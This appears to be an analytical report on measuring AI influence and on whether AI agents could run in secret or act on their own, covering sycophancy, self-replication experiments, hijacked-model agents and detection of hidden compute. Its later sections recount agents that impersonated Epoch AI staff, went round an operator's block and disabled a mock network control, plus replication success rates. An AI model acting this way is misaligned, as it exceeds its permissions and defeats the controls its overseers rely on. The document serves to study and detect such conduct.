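In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an Israeli address. The institute published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains how the company knew that people were directing the work. The operators wrote their requests in Russian, told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign of this, and used software that disguised their location. One repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of the campaign channels' posts.

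These instructions are much better evidence of steering than the timing of posts because they show what the operators wanted, but they don't show whether a person approved each post. Other campaigns left similar evidence. Some accounts described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) were used to ask ChatGPT to write and polish work reports about the operations, which suggests that somebody expected to read them.

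Outsiders can't see any of this. *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an earlier case in which six X accounts posted text that matched comments produced by a single ChatGPT account. To readers of X, the accounts would have looked like six different people. OpenAI could connect them because it had the original text, which it would have lacked if the operators had run an open-weight model.

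OpenAI judged the Burke campaign's immediate impact to be limited. Typical posts got few views, although its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Those figures measure how many people might have seen the material, not how many changed their minds. Much of the campaign also did not involve ChatGPT. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. To measure what AI contributed, one would have to compare the campaign with the same campaign run by hired writers, rather than with no campaign.

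### The word "these" in a million papers

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delves", "potential" and "these". Researchers can use this to estimate how much scientific writing has had a model's help, though they can't prove it for any single paper. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) introduced the method for abstracts. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) applied a refined version to the full texts of 1.19 million papers.

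They start with how often a word appeared before chatbots. For "these", they fitted a straight line to the share of abstracts that contained it in each month from 2018 to 2022. Extended to December 2025, the line gives an expected share of 33%. The observed share was 50%, an excess of 17 percentage points, or about 170 in every 1,000 abstracts.

Nobody can say which 170 they were. Even if models put "these" into every abstract they edited, the word would be only about three times as likely to appear in those abstracts as in others, so finding it proves very little about any one abstract.

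The 17% is a lower bound on the share of abstracts that a model helped with. It misses those that a model edited without using the word, and those that would have contained it anyway. Holzwarth and colleagues can correct for the second group. Let $\beta$ be the share of abstracts that had a model's help, $p_h$ the share of unaided abstracts containing the word, and $p_m$ the share of aided ones. The observed share $q$ is then

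$$q = (1-\beta)\,p_h + \beta\,p_m.$$

Nobody knows $p_m$, but it can't be more than 1. Putting in 1 and solving for $\beta$ gives

$$\beta \ge \frac{q - p_h}{1 - p_h} = \frac{0.50 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.25.$$

So at least a quarter of the abstracts had help. If 250 in 1,000 had help and all of them contained "these", a third of the other 750 would contain it anyway, adding about 250 and bringing the total to the observed 500. With many fewer aided abstracts, the total would fall short of 500.

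Holzwarth and colleagues get closer to the true figure by counting papers that contain at least one word from a set of such markers. If the set is large enough, nearly every AI-aided paper contains one, so setting $p_m$ to 1 is almost right. They estimate that a model helped with 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers in December 2025. For 2024 they estimate 31% and 52%, while earlier studies that used only the simple gap reported 12% to 16%.

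A paper counts towards the 89% even if a model polished only one paragraph. In random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods. The figures don't show how many authors hid this help, or whether the model did more than correct their English.

The estimate's main weakness is that it depends on projecting a trend three years ahead. In 2025, 95% of full papers contained a marker from one fixed set, and the resulting estimate of 68% implies that about 84% of unaided papers were expected to contain one. If people had started using these words more themselves after reading so many machine-edited papers, and the share of unaided papers with a marker had risen to 90%, the same formula would give only 50%. Some authors now avoid the best-known markers, which makes the estimate too low. Holzwarth and colleagues believe that such changes are smaller and slower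 than the effect of direct editing. Surveys give this view some support, since over 70% of respondents to one in mid-2025 said they used language models for help with writing.

If people do pick up the words, a count of machine-edited papers may wrongly include papers they wrote themselves. But their adopting the words is also AI influence on language, and arguably the more interesting kind. Speech is a better place to look for it, because people rarely run a conversation through a chatbot first. Holzwarth and colleagues cite some evidence that people have picked up the words in speech.

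The effect on published English is clear in either case. In 2022, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one marker, compared with 79% of papers from elsewhere. By 2025 the shares were 96% and 95%, a convergence that hardly any of these authors can have intended.

### Flattery, goblins and spirals

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

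OpenAI's own guidelines discourage flattery, so the developer apparently didn't choose this result. It is less clear whether users did. Their requests can't have changed enough over two days to explain the model's behaviour. But their ratings helped to train the model, and people who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. They may have liked individual pleasant answers without wanting a model that flattered them.

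User demand is a less likely explanation for the goblins in ChatGPT's writing. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures. According to The Deep Feed (2026), a news site that summarised the company's findings, that personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's traffic but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". For the same amount of traffic, the word appeared about 78 times as often with the Nerdy personality as without it.

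Those numbers alone wouldn't rule out user demand, because people who pick a nerdy chatbot may talk about fantasy games more. OpenAI's explanation is convincing because of the record of the rewards. An outsider without that record could ask the model the same neutral questions with and without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI's word counts and this test both measure the models' answers, so neither shows any influence on people. To find out whether users picked up the habit, a researcher could check whether they mention goblins more than expected in their own writing.

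*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay based on hundreds of Reddit accounts, describes similar personas that appeared in unrelated ChatGPT conversations. The personas were preoccupied with spirals, recursion and their own consciousness, and users who believed they had "awakened" them posted manifestos on their behalf. The essay reports almost no such cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, mostly with GPT-4o. The flattery update came about three weeks too late to have started the surge, and the essay suggests that an update on 27 March may have done so.

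Imitation is a serious alternative explanation. Users shared "seed" prompts meant to call up such a persona, so two strangers may get the same persona because they pasted in the same text. In the few transcripts found for *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, the user had often started with a seed, and about half of the seeds tested for the essay also worked on a later model. User demand is another plausible explanation, since many of the users were already interested in mysticism. One reader commented on the essay that these users might believe they were helping fellow sentient beings.

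A researcher could test both explanations by opening new accounts with no stored memories and holding long conversations about ordinary subjects, without any seed prompt. Half the accounts would use the model from before 27 March and half the one from after. If spirals appeared far more often with the later model, neither users' tastes nor copied prompts could explain the difference. An accident of training, like the one behind the goblins, would still be a much better explanation than a hidden aim. *Persona Parasitology* proposes a different test. If the personas spread like parasites, those that get their users to post a lot should do more harm than those that stay in private chats. Such a result would be hard to interpret, because people who are already unwell may post more.

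### Where a comparison is available

The best stand-in for $Y_0$ is a comparison group chosen at random. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 was instructed to strengthen some people's political views, weaken other people's, and discuss non-political topics with the rest, who served as the comparison group. Talking politics with the AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but the experiment found no evidence that the AI could strengthen those views, even when instructed to.

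An effect too small for an experiment of that size could still matter. Suppose that a chatbot moves support for some policy from 50% to 50.5% among its users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, when about half of people hold the opinion, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2}$$

people. For $\delta = 0.005$, that is about 157,000 in each group. Yet half a percent of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is 2.5 million people.

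Few organisations other than AI developers could run an experiment that large. Developers already give different users different versions of a model before a release, so they have groups to compare. OpenAI did this with the flattering update, but it measured whether people liked the model and how they used it, not what they came to believe. It could also have asked consenting users a few survey questions about their beliefs.

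To measure AI's influence on writing, one can compare new documents with those written before chatbots. Few other events would make scientists suddenly write "delves" more often. Old opinion surveys are less useful for measuring influence on beliefs, because wars, elections and prices also change opinions. To measure the effect of a covert campaign, a platform could hide a suspected account's posts from a random half of the people who would otherwise see them, then survey both halves. Outsiders who can see only the posts cannot make this comparison.

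Even a perfect experiment measures only the effect of having one more conversation or using a different model. People in the comparison group still talk to friends who use chatbots and read articles that chatbots helped write. As AI influences more people, it gets harder to tell what people would have believed without it.

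## Could an AI run in secret with few people or none aware of it?

Any running AI uses somebody's hardware, and somebody pays for the electricity. An agent with nobody in charge would have to earn that money or run at the expense of someone who hasn't noticed. The people behind a secret model far stronger than the known ones would have a much larger bill to hide, and all of them would have to keep quiet.

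### Eight chips and a monthly bill

A language model consists mainly of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a computer has to hold them in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, holds 141 GB, so the model needs

$$\frac{1{,}000}{141} \approx 7.1$$

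chips, or eight in practice. Together they hold 1,128 GB, which leaves 128 GB for the text that the model is working on. Eight such chips fit in one server.

The price of renting chips depends on the provider and the length of the contract. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, eight chips cost about $23,400 for a 730-hour month. At $2, they would cost half that.

A less capable agent needs much less hardware. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters on a single 80 GB chip, which would cost about $2,900 a month at the assumed price. In 2025, the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). An agent with its own copy of a model would therefore not have to be far behind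 the best closed models.

An agent that calls a commercial model over the internet needs none of this hardware. Bollinger and colleagues estimated that a very active agent would cost $75 a day, or about $2,300 a month. But the provider sees every call and can stop the agent by closing its account.

The computing bill is a clue that an AI may be running in secret. Someone who finds $23,400 of unexplained computing on an invoice will probably look into it, though a large company might take a while. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, says an agent could move to outside hardware where "the people who are paying just don't know that you're there".

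### An agent on other people's computers

Criminals have already tried to run AI agents on other people's models, at the owners' expense. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a honeypot that imitated an unprotected AI service. An agent looking for models to hijack found it and sent it a full set of instructions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including breaking into systems, stealing passwords and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. Symantec published its findings on 21 October.

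"Running a model always costs someone money," the researchers wrote. The operators used a hijacked model, so its owner paid, and they had no account of their own for a provider to ban.

TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* explains that people built the agent for ordinary theft and wrote its instructions, although the headline calls it "rogue". Its mode for running unattended is named after Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

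Symantec also saw a plan but not the results. The honeypot never ran the attacker's tools, so the researchers did not see the agent complete 100,000 actions, or even one break-in. They counted more than 127,000 outside requests to the honeypot, but did not say how many attackers sent them or how many victims the agent had.

The agent's design still matters for the third claim, that an agent runs with nobody in charge. Its tools included ways to find more exposed services and access keys, which Symantec read as "a design meant to sustain itself, with each compromise capable of funding the next". If the operators lost interest or went to prison, an agent like this might carry on without them, as abandoned malware has done before. The Conficker worm appeared in 2008 and was still infecting computers more than ten years later. Conficker, though, was a small program that could sit unnoticed on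 an old office machine, whereas an agent has to keep finding access to a large model, and any owner of that access who notices can cut it off.

### Can an agent copy itself?

An agent on one server ends when somebody switches that server off. To survive discovery, it needs a working copy elsewhere.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested skills an AI would need to run in secret, such as obtaining money and computing power and setting up a model on a new machine. Success rates rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that models did best at the early stages and struggled to copy themselves onto new hardware and keep access to it. The tests used simplified environments, and AISI warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in reality. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous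 lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's judgement that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". AISI had no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being told to.

Newer tests combined the steps. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, the nonprofit that set up the decoy server for hacking agents, told agents to break into a server, copy an open-weight model onto it and start the model there. An attempt counted as successful only if the copy answered requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the 27-billion-parameter open-weight model running on a single chip each succeeded in 33%.

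These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so with refusals included it made a working copy in 15%. The servers were also easy targets, each with one simple flaw and no defences. The commercial models were not copying themselves, because they have no access to their own parameters, which their developers keep. An agent running on Claude that "replicated" left behind a copy of Qwen, a different and generally weaker model. The results for open-weight models are therefore more relevant to an agent with nobody in charge, even though their percentages are lower.

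In one longer experiment, Air and colleagues gave a single instruction to an agent on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. Nobody intervened during the run, but the researchers had supplied every machine with a suitable chip and a security flaw to find. On the open internet, an agent would have to find machines that are both badly protected and equipped with expensive AI chips. The shortage of such machines probably limits an agent more than a low success rate does, since software can retry failed attempts.

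Extra copies protect an AI less than they would if each had to be found separately. If ten copies each have an independent 50% chance of escaping a search, the chance that at least one survives is 99.9%. But the copies all run the same model and are likely to produce similar traffic, so a defender who recognises one can look for the rest. If they all survive or fail together, the chance that any survive is 50%, the same as for a single copy.

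### "Sovereign agents"

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines self-sovereign agents as AI systems that can "economically sustain and extend their own operation without human involvement", and calls them a near-term possibility. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* lists four requirements: the agent must earn money, keep it in a digital wallet whose keys it holds, buy its own computing power, and copy itself to persist. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July met none of these requirements.

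Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* makes the same point about hardware. Those agents reached the outside internet, but the model behind them never left OpenAI's machines, so someone could have stopped them by cutting the power to the right computers. But the essay predicts that truly sovereign agents will exist "sooner or later" and suggests that today's best systems may already have the necessary abilities.

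Meeting all four requirements at once, month after month, is harder than ITWeb suggests. ITWeb considers the remaining gap small because anyone can buy services that meet each requirement. But suppose an agent has no savings and a 90% chance each month of earning enough to pay its bill. Its chance of lasting a year is $0.9^{12}$, or 28%. With a 99% chance each month, it would be 89%. A demonstration in which an agent earned a little money once would not show which monthly chance is closer to the truth.

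In the autumn of 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report on the subject by Ben Hayum. Digi24's fairly full account, *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, shows that the report is a projection. Sovereign agents "could" obtain computing power, spread across networks and resist being shut down. The report attracted headlines about the next great danger from AI, and readers could easily have thought such agents had already been found. Hayum puts the agents that escaped during the summer in a separate category, "persistent agents".

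The nearest thing to a real case in that account is Conway, a platform launched in February 2026. Its developers claimed to have built an AI that could earn enough to support itself, reproduce and evolve without people. But Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora* relays the report's caution that agents had limited abilities at the time, though they have improved a good deal since. A developer's claim is also weak evidence that a product works as described. Neither account mentions an agent that kept running after its operator lost control of it.

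Hayum describes three ways an agent might become sovereign. Someone might tell it to survive, someone might give it a task so long or difficult that it never ends, or it might conclude that it can do its job best by continuing to exist. In all three cases the agent could still be working towards a goal that a person gave it, so even confirming that an agent is sovereign would establish only the third claim, not the fifth.

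### Amodei's swarm

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the boldest recent forecast about such agents. In a September 2026 argument for slower AI development, he wrote that a swarm capable of taking over the entire internet could be only 6 to 12 months away, or between March and September 2027. His opinion carries some weight because he knows the unreleased models of at least one company, but outsiders can't check the basis for his forecast.

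Gulf News collected several replies. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that OpenAI's agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in a badly secured sandbox. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, of the security company SentinelOne, called the Hugging Face break-in negligence. He sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, but his criticism does not favor the company. Both men may be right about July, but that would not refute Amodei, because a swarm could do great damage while following its training, and negligence could happen again.

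John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, disputed the forecast itself. He said the fear would be more realistic if there were evidence that one of these models could replicate on other systems, and that the cleverest ones need "massive data centers just to run them". Air and colleagues had already published such evidence in May, at least for small open-weight models on undefended servers. Serving millions of customers does take enormous data centres, but one copy of a trillion-parameter model needs one server. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, and a model several times larger would need several times as many chips.

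Thickstun's argument is stronger for large groups of agents. About 1,200 agents took part in the activity around Hugging Face. If one server could handle 50 of them at a time (again an assumption), they would need 24 servers with 192 chips in total. Few badly protected organisations have that much idle AI hardware, and a swarm able to control the internet would presumably be far larger. A swarm could instead run on commercial models through stolen accounts, but then a handful of providers could shut most of it down.

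Even if Amodei is right, his forecast gives little support to the idea of a hidden AI, because a swarm that took over the internet would be extremely conspicuous. A few dozen copies that did very little would be harder to notice, but we can't tell from any forecast for 2027 whether such copies exist now.

### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

The fourth claim, that a model far stronger than any known one is in secret use, sounds similar to laboratories' ordinary practice of testing and using new models internally before releasing them. Their staff therefore often work with better models than customers can buy.

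AISI, a government institute, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later found the final version substantially more capable, as Mowshowitz notes in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. He expects that more improvement of this kind goes on "invisibly to us, in the background". He is probably right, but his example involves successive versions of one model, and AISI was able to test both.

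The owner of a secret model two or three years ahead of everyone else would have to give up the revenue from selling it while competitors kept improving. A company might accept that if using the model to speed up its own research was worth more than selling it, and a government might want exclusive use of it. But known developers have tended to stay within months of one another, so a lead of years would require an exceptional advance as well as exceptional secrecy.

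### Chips, buildings and power

Most research on finding covert AI projects comes from people designing international agreements to limit AI. They study how inspectors would catch a country or company that cheated, and the same methods would reveal a secret laboratory.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares methods of detecting sites of different sizes, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size, so satellites can usually pick it out. One automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. At 1,000 chips, the cooling resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a 100-chip site fits in a shipping container.

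Those estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten say they cannot rule out sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips going undetected, though they consider the larger size difficult to conceal. They don't give a single probability of detection because it depends on what intelligence agencies can do, which is hard to judge from public information.

Chip purchases provide another check. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. But Epoch has identified the sites of only about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

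Even if all of those million missing chips belonged to one secret project, which is implausible, it would have only about 5% of the world's supply. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, so a million similar chips would draw about 1,300 MW, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. It is easier to imagine hiding 100,000 chips, particularly if a state generates the electricity itself, but known companies have far more hardware than that. A hidden project is therefore unlikely to get years ahead just by having more chips.

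The possibility that a secret project could get ahead with a better method is harder to dismiss. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges AI research harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes. Only chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips. A small team developing a better method would be nearly invisible from above. But the team would still have to use the method to train a model, which would require a large site unless the method also needed far less computing power.

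A well-known company could secretly train a model in a publicly known data centre and claim that the chips were answering customers' requests. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a way to catch this with a meter that reads the site's power at least twice a second. The method looks for training in which many chips work in step, checking the readings in 300-second windows. The best-disguised runs are hard to spot in a single window, but the method flags their windows at several times the 1% rate for an honest site.

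The difference builds up over time. If a disguised run triggers a flag in 3% of windows, it will produce about nine flags in a day's 288 windows, compared with about three at an honest site. Over 30 days the totals are about 259 and 86, and if the windows are roughly independent, chance can't plausibly explain the gap. Some disguises lower the detection rate further, but they slow the chips or make the training less efficient.

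So far this is a tool for inspectors with access to the site. It also wouldn't expose a laboratory that admits to training models and lies only about how good they are.

### People who might talk

Staff and suppliers may be more likely than satellites to expose a secret project. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists employees, contractors and suspicious neighbours as possible whistleblowers, and suggests that governments also watch customs records for key components.

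Suppose that $N$ people know a secret and that each independently has a chance $s$ of revealing it in a given year. The chance that it stays secret for the year is

$$(1-s)^N.$$

If 2,000 people know a secret and each has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that it stays secret for the year is about 14%. With 50 people, it is about 95%. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate the yearly chance per person from real cases in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). His lowest figure, derived from the US surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed, was about 4 in a million. At that rate, 2,000 people would have a more than 99% chance of keeping a secret for a year. The true rate for well-kept secrets may be even lower, because Grimes could study only secrets that had come out.

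The absence of leaks is much stronger evidence against a secret AI at a company than at an intelligence agency. AI companies have been bad at keeping secrets, as the leaks to Reuters about OpenAI's Q* project and the German wiki showed. If one had a model years ahead of its rivals, we would probably have heard something specific by now. Intelligence agencies vet their staff for discretion and can prosecute people who talk.

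Even a secret military project can become public when it needs outside contractors. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes ECHOTRIBBLE, a plan for agents that would enter an enemy's network, copy themselves to nearby devices and erase themselves afterwards. Army operators could set in advance what the agents attack and where, but the agents would report back as little as possible. The plan became public because journalist Sam Biddle of The Intercept obtained documents the Army had circulated to contractors. A notice seeking proposals had also been on a public procurement website since 16 July. It isn't known whether a working tool exists, so outsiders learned of the project before there was any confirmed AI to detect. The public has no comparable way of learning about programmes that rely on people and equipment an agency already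 has.

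## What must be shown before one can say that an AI acted on its own?

On 20 October 2026, about 40 AI agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research group that traces AI chips and maintains FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. The agents searched for administrators' passwords and private logs of past FrontierMath evaluations. Epoch noticed them and gave them a way to write to its staff. Within three hours they had sent 36,411 requests to a test endpoint, an address Epoch had set up for automated requests, and left 487 messages. In some of these messages they posed as Epoch employees, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of what both organisations involved have published.

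Epoch AI described this and two later events in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* and said the agents had reached no private data. It published the report on 13 November, according to its *Our latest work*, so the public learned of the agents after 24 days.

Anyone who says that the agents acted on their own needs up to six findings, and each takes more evidence than the one before:

| Finding | What suffices | Often mistaken for proof | Who holds the decisive record |
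|---|---|---|---|
| The activity is unusual | A comparison with the site's normal traffic | A large number with nothing to compare it to | Site owner |
| It is automated | A pace that people could not keep up | Repetitive or odd text | Site owner |
| A language model chooses the steps | Several sensible reactions in a row to things no programmer could have foreseen | Fluent text, or a visitor that names itself after a model | Operator and model provider, though a site owner can get close |
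| No person is steering | A full record of instructions and approvals | Activity day and night | Operator |
| The means were unauthorised | The operator's instructions and rules, set beside what the agent did | The site owner's objection | Operator, with the site's log |
| The aim was the system's own | Pursuit of a goal that continues when the task changes or ends, and that serves no assigned task | Secrecy, persistence, or talk of wanting things | Operator and developer |

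A later finding can hold even if an earlier one does not. For example, an agent can do something its operator has forbidden even if the operator approves most of its steps.

### What Epoch could work out alone

Epoch could establish from its own logs that the activity was unusual and automated. Hardly anybody has an ordinary reason to use a test endpoint, so 36,411 requests stand out, whereas a single search-engine crawler might send as many to a popular public page without attracting attention. The requests arrived at about 3.4 a second. It is implausible that people sent them by hand, since that would have taken forty people each sending a request every 12 seconds for three hours.

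The message line is the best evidence that language models were choosing the steps. Epoch had only just opened it, so no programmer could have scripted its use in advance, yet the agents used it sensibly, introducing themselves as engineers or auditors who needed the benchmark's results. A person could have written any one of those messages, but probably not all of them, because they arrived every 22 seconds on average.

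That still doesn't rule out a script that passes each new page to a language model but otherwise follows a fixed plan. Epoch could have tested for this by giving visitors different information and checking whether their next requests followed from the information they received, like a honeypot test with several steps.

Epoch's logs could not show whether someone had ordered the impersonation. A person could have done so with one sentence sent to all 40 agents, and the traffic would have looked the same. The logs also could not show the motive, because a thief who wanted to sell the benchmark's answers would have looked for the same files as a developer hoping to raise its own model's score.

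### What only the operator could tell it

The next morning Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, told Epoch that the agents were its own. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that the company had discovered what the agents were doing by rereading their transcripts.

Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that Trajectory asked the agents for the official answers to ten FrontierMath problems that do not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. Trajectory wanted to know whether they would take unauthorised actions when no permitted action could succeed. Agents given those instructions would be expected to persist, so their persistence is almost no evidence of an aim that nobody assigned, though an outsider who saw only the traffic might have mistaken it for the agents' own obsession.

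Even the number of agents has to come from the operator, because a site can count addresses and accounts but not the programs behind them. Punto Informatico reports 80 agents, while other outlets report about 40 for the first day, perhaps because its figure includes later runs.

Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory says it never asked for break-ins or impersonation, but admits it did not have Epoch's permission beforehand. On Trajectory's account, the agents chose these means themselves. It is less clear whether the means were unauthorised on that first day, because Trajectory had designed the experiment to see whether the agents would use them and had told the agents to let nothing stop them. Unless the instructions also prohibited attacking the site, the means were unauthorised only in the sense that nobody had approved them.

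The evidence from 23 October is better. The two organisations had agreed to continue on a local copy of the website, but some agents recognised the copy and got back to the real one. Trajectory blocked them, and one returned by another route. By then the operator had put up a barrier whose purpose was hard to mistake, and the agents went round it. Investigators also found that agents had been sharing techniques through shared storage, as OpenAI's agents had before the attack on Hugging Face.

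From 26 October, Epoch agreed to take part in further experiments, knowing that the agents would have internet access. The agents sent more than 65,000 requests to the endpoint, and they again attacked the database and posed as staff. Epoch's logs for 20 and 26 October would look much alike, even though Epoch had agreed to the later experiment and had known nothing of the earlier one.

Trajectory then moved the tests to environments with no internet connection, where the agents disabled a mock control on network access in all three completed runs. Three runs are too few to show that the agents do this consistently, since a model that did it only 37% of the time would still do it three times in a row about once in 20. Trajectory suspended its tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*.

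At about the same time, the AI search company Perplexity had a similar outside view of an attack, and then it also saw the operator's files. In late October, someone set agents to steal Perplexity credentials that would give him access to AI models on Amazon's cloud. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) reports that the attacker had left more than 10,000 files open on his own server, and that Perplexity found them while the attack was still going on. His software, Cairn, takes a goal from its operator and hands out tasks to agents. One agent created 276 more tasks in 19.5 hours, or about one every four minutes. A patient team could have approved each task at that rate, so the timing alone would not have ruled out human direction. The files are much better evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Attacker Bombards Perplexity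 with Thousands of Requests* quotes the company's summary: "One operator prompt, hundreds of self-directed tasks".

Those agents then broke into two other companies, which makes the case more harmful than Epoch's. But as far as anyone can tell, their operator wanted them to break in. They chose their own steps and used criminal means that he had authorised.

An agent can also be mistaken about what it is allowed to do. Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) relays Google's account of a security test run in May by an outside firm, Irregular. Google's Gemini model guessed the credentials for three real companies' websites. Google says the model mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases. If that is right, the model exceeded its permission without knowing it. The companies' logs would show the same guesses whether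 or not it knew. The transcript of the model's reasoning could support Google's account, although what a model writes before it acts does not always reliably show why it acted.

Independent investigators also need these records. Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI for its part in investigating the Hugging Face attack, but the investigators still had to work from transcripts that OpenAI supplied.

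### Why the model's identity stayed unverified

Trajectory says the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new model. Epoch says it did not independently verify this, and GeekWeek notes that the identification comes from Trajectory alone.

Epoch could not check directly, because a website receives an agent's requests but not its calls to the model. Asking the agents would not have helped much either, because their answers could be unreliable, as with the Tencent agents that had introduced themselves as Claude.

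Properly checking which model wrote the 487 messages would require records from more than one party. If Google's logs showed the same text as output from Gemini 4 Argon on Trajectory's account at matching times, little doubt would remain. Epoch has only the messages. It could compare their style with samples from known models, but that would give only a probability, and two versions of one model may write very similarly. Trajectory is probably telling the truth, since it has no obvious motive to name the wrong model and Google could expose the mistake. Punto Informatico reports that Google has been told about the tests.

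Google developed the model, but Trajectory was operating it and was responsible for the failures of permission and containment. The headline in Tom's Hardware instead describes Google as losing control of its AIs.

When Hugging Face announced in July that its servers had been attacked, it had detailed logs of the attack but did not know which model was responsible or who was running it, as the forensic software company Elcomsoft points out. OpenAI identified both five days later.

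### Goal-seekers and fixed rules

One must show that a system had an aim before one can show that the aim was its own. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a formal way to do the first. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some things by their mechanism, such as a planet's orbit, and others by goals and beliefs, such as an animal's search for food. The method compares how well the two kinds of explanation predict the same behaviour.

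Orseau, McGill and Legg call a system an "agent" if it is best described by the goal it pursues, and a "device" if it is best described by a rule that turns each input into an output. Their agent need not contain a language model, so "goal-seeker" is a less confusing name for it here. Let $b$ be the observed behaviour, and let $w_G$ and $w_R$ be the prior probabilities that the system is a goal-seeker or a fixed rule. Bayes' rule gives

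$$P(G \mid b) = \frac{w_G\,P(b \mid G)}{w_G\,P(b \mid G) + w_R\,P(b \mid R)}.$$

The observer doesn't know which goal or which rule to test, so each explanation is an average over many candidates, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand:

$$P(b \mid G) = \sum_g w_g\,P(b \mid g), \qquad P(b \mid R) = \sum_r w_r\,P(b \mid r).$$

Orseau, McGill and Legg try this on an object moving around a small grid, but it works equally well on a program moving through a website. Suppose the program visits five pages in an archive, each with four links, one of which leads towards a particular file. The program picks that link all five times.

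Say that there are ten files it might be after, all equally likely, and that a goal-seeker picks the best link 90% of the time. If the other nine files lie in other directions, they contribute almost nothing, and

$$P(b \mid G) \approx 0.1 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.059.$$

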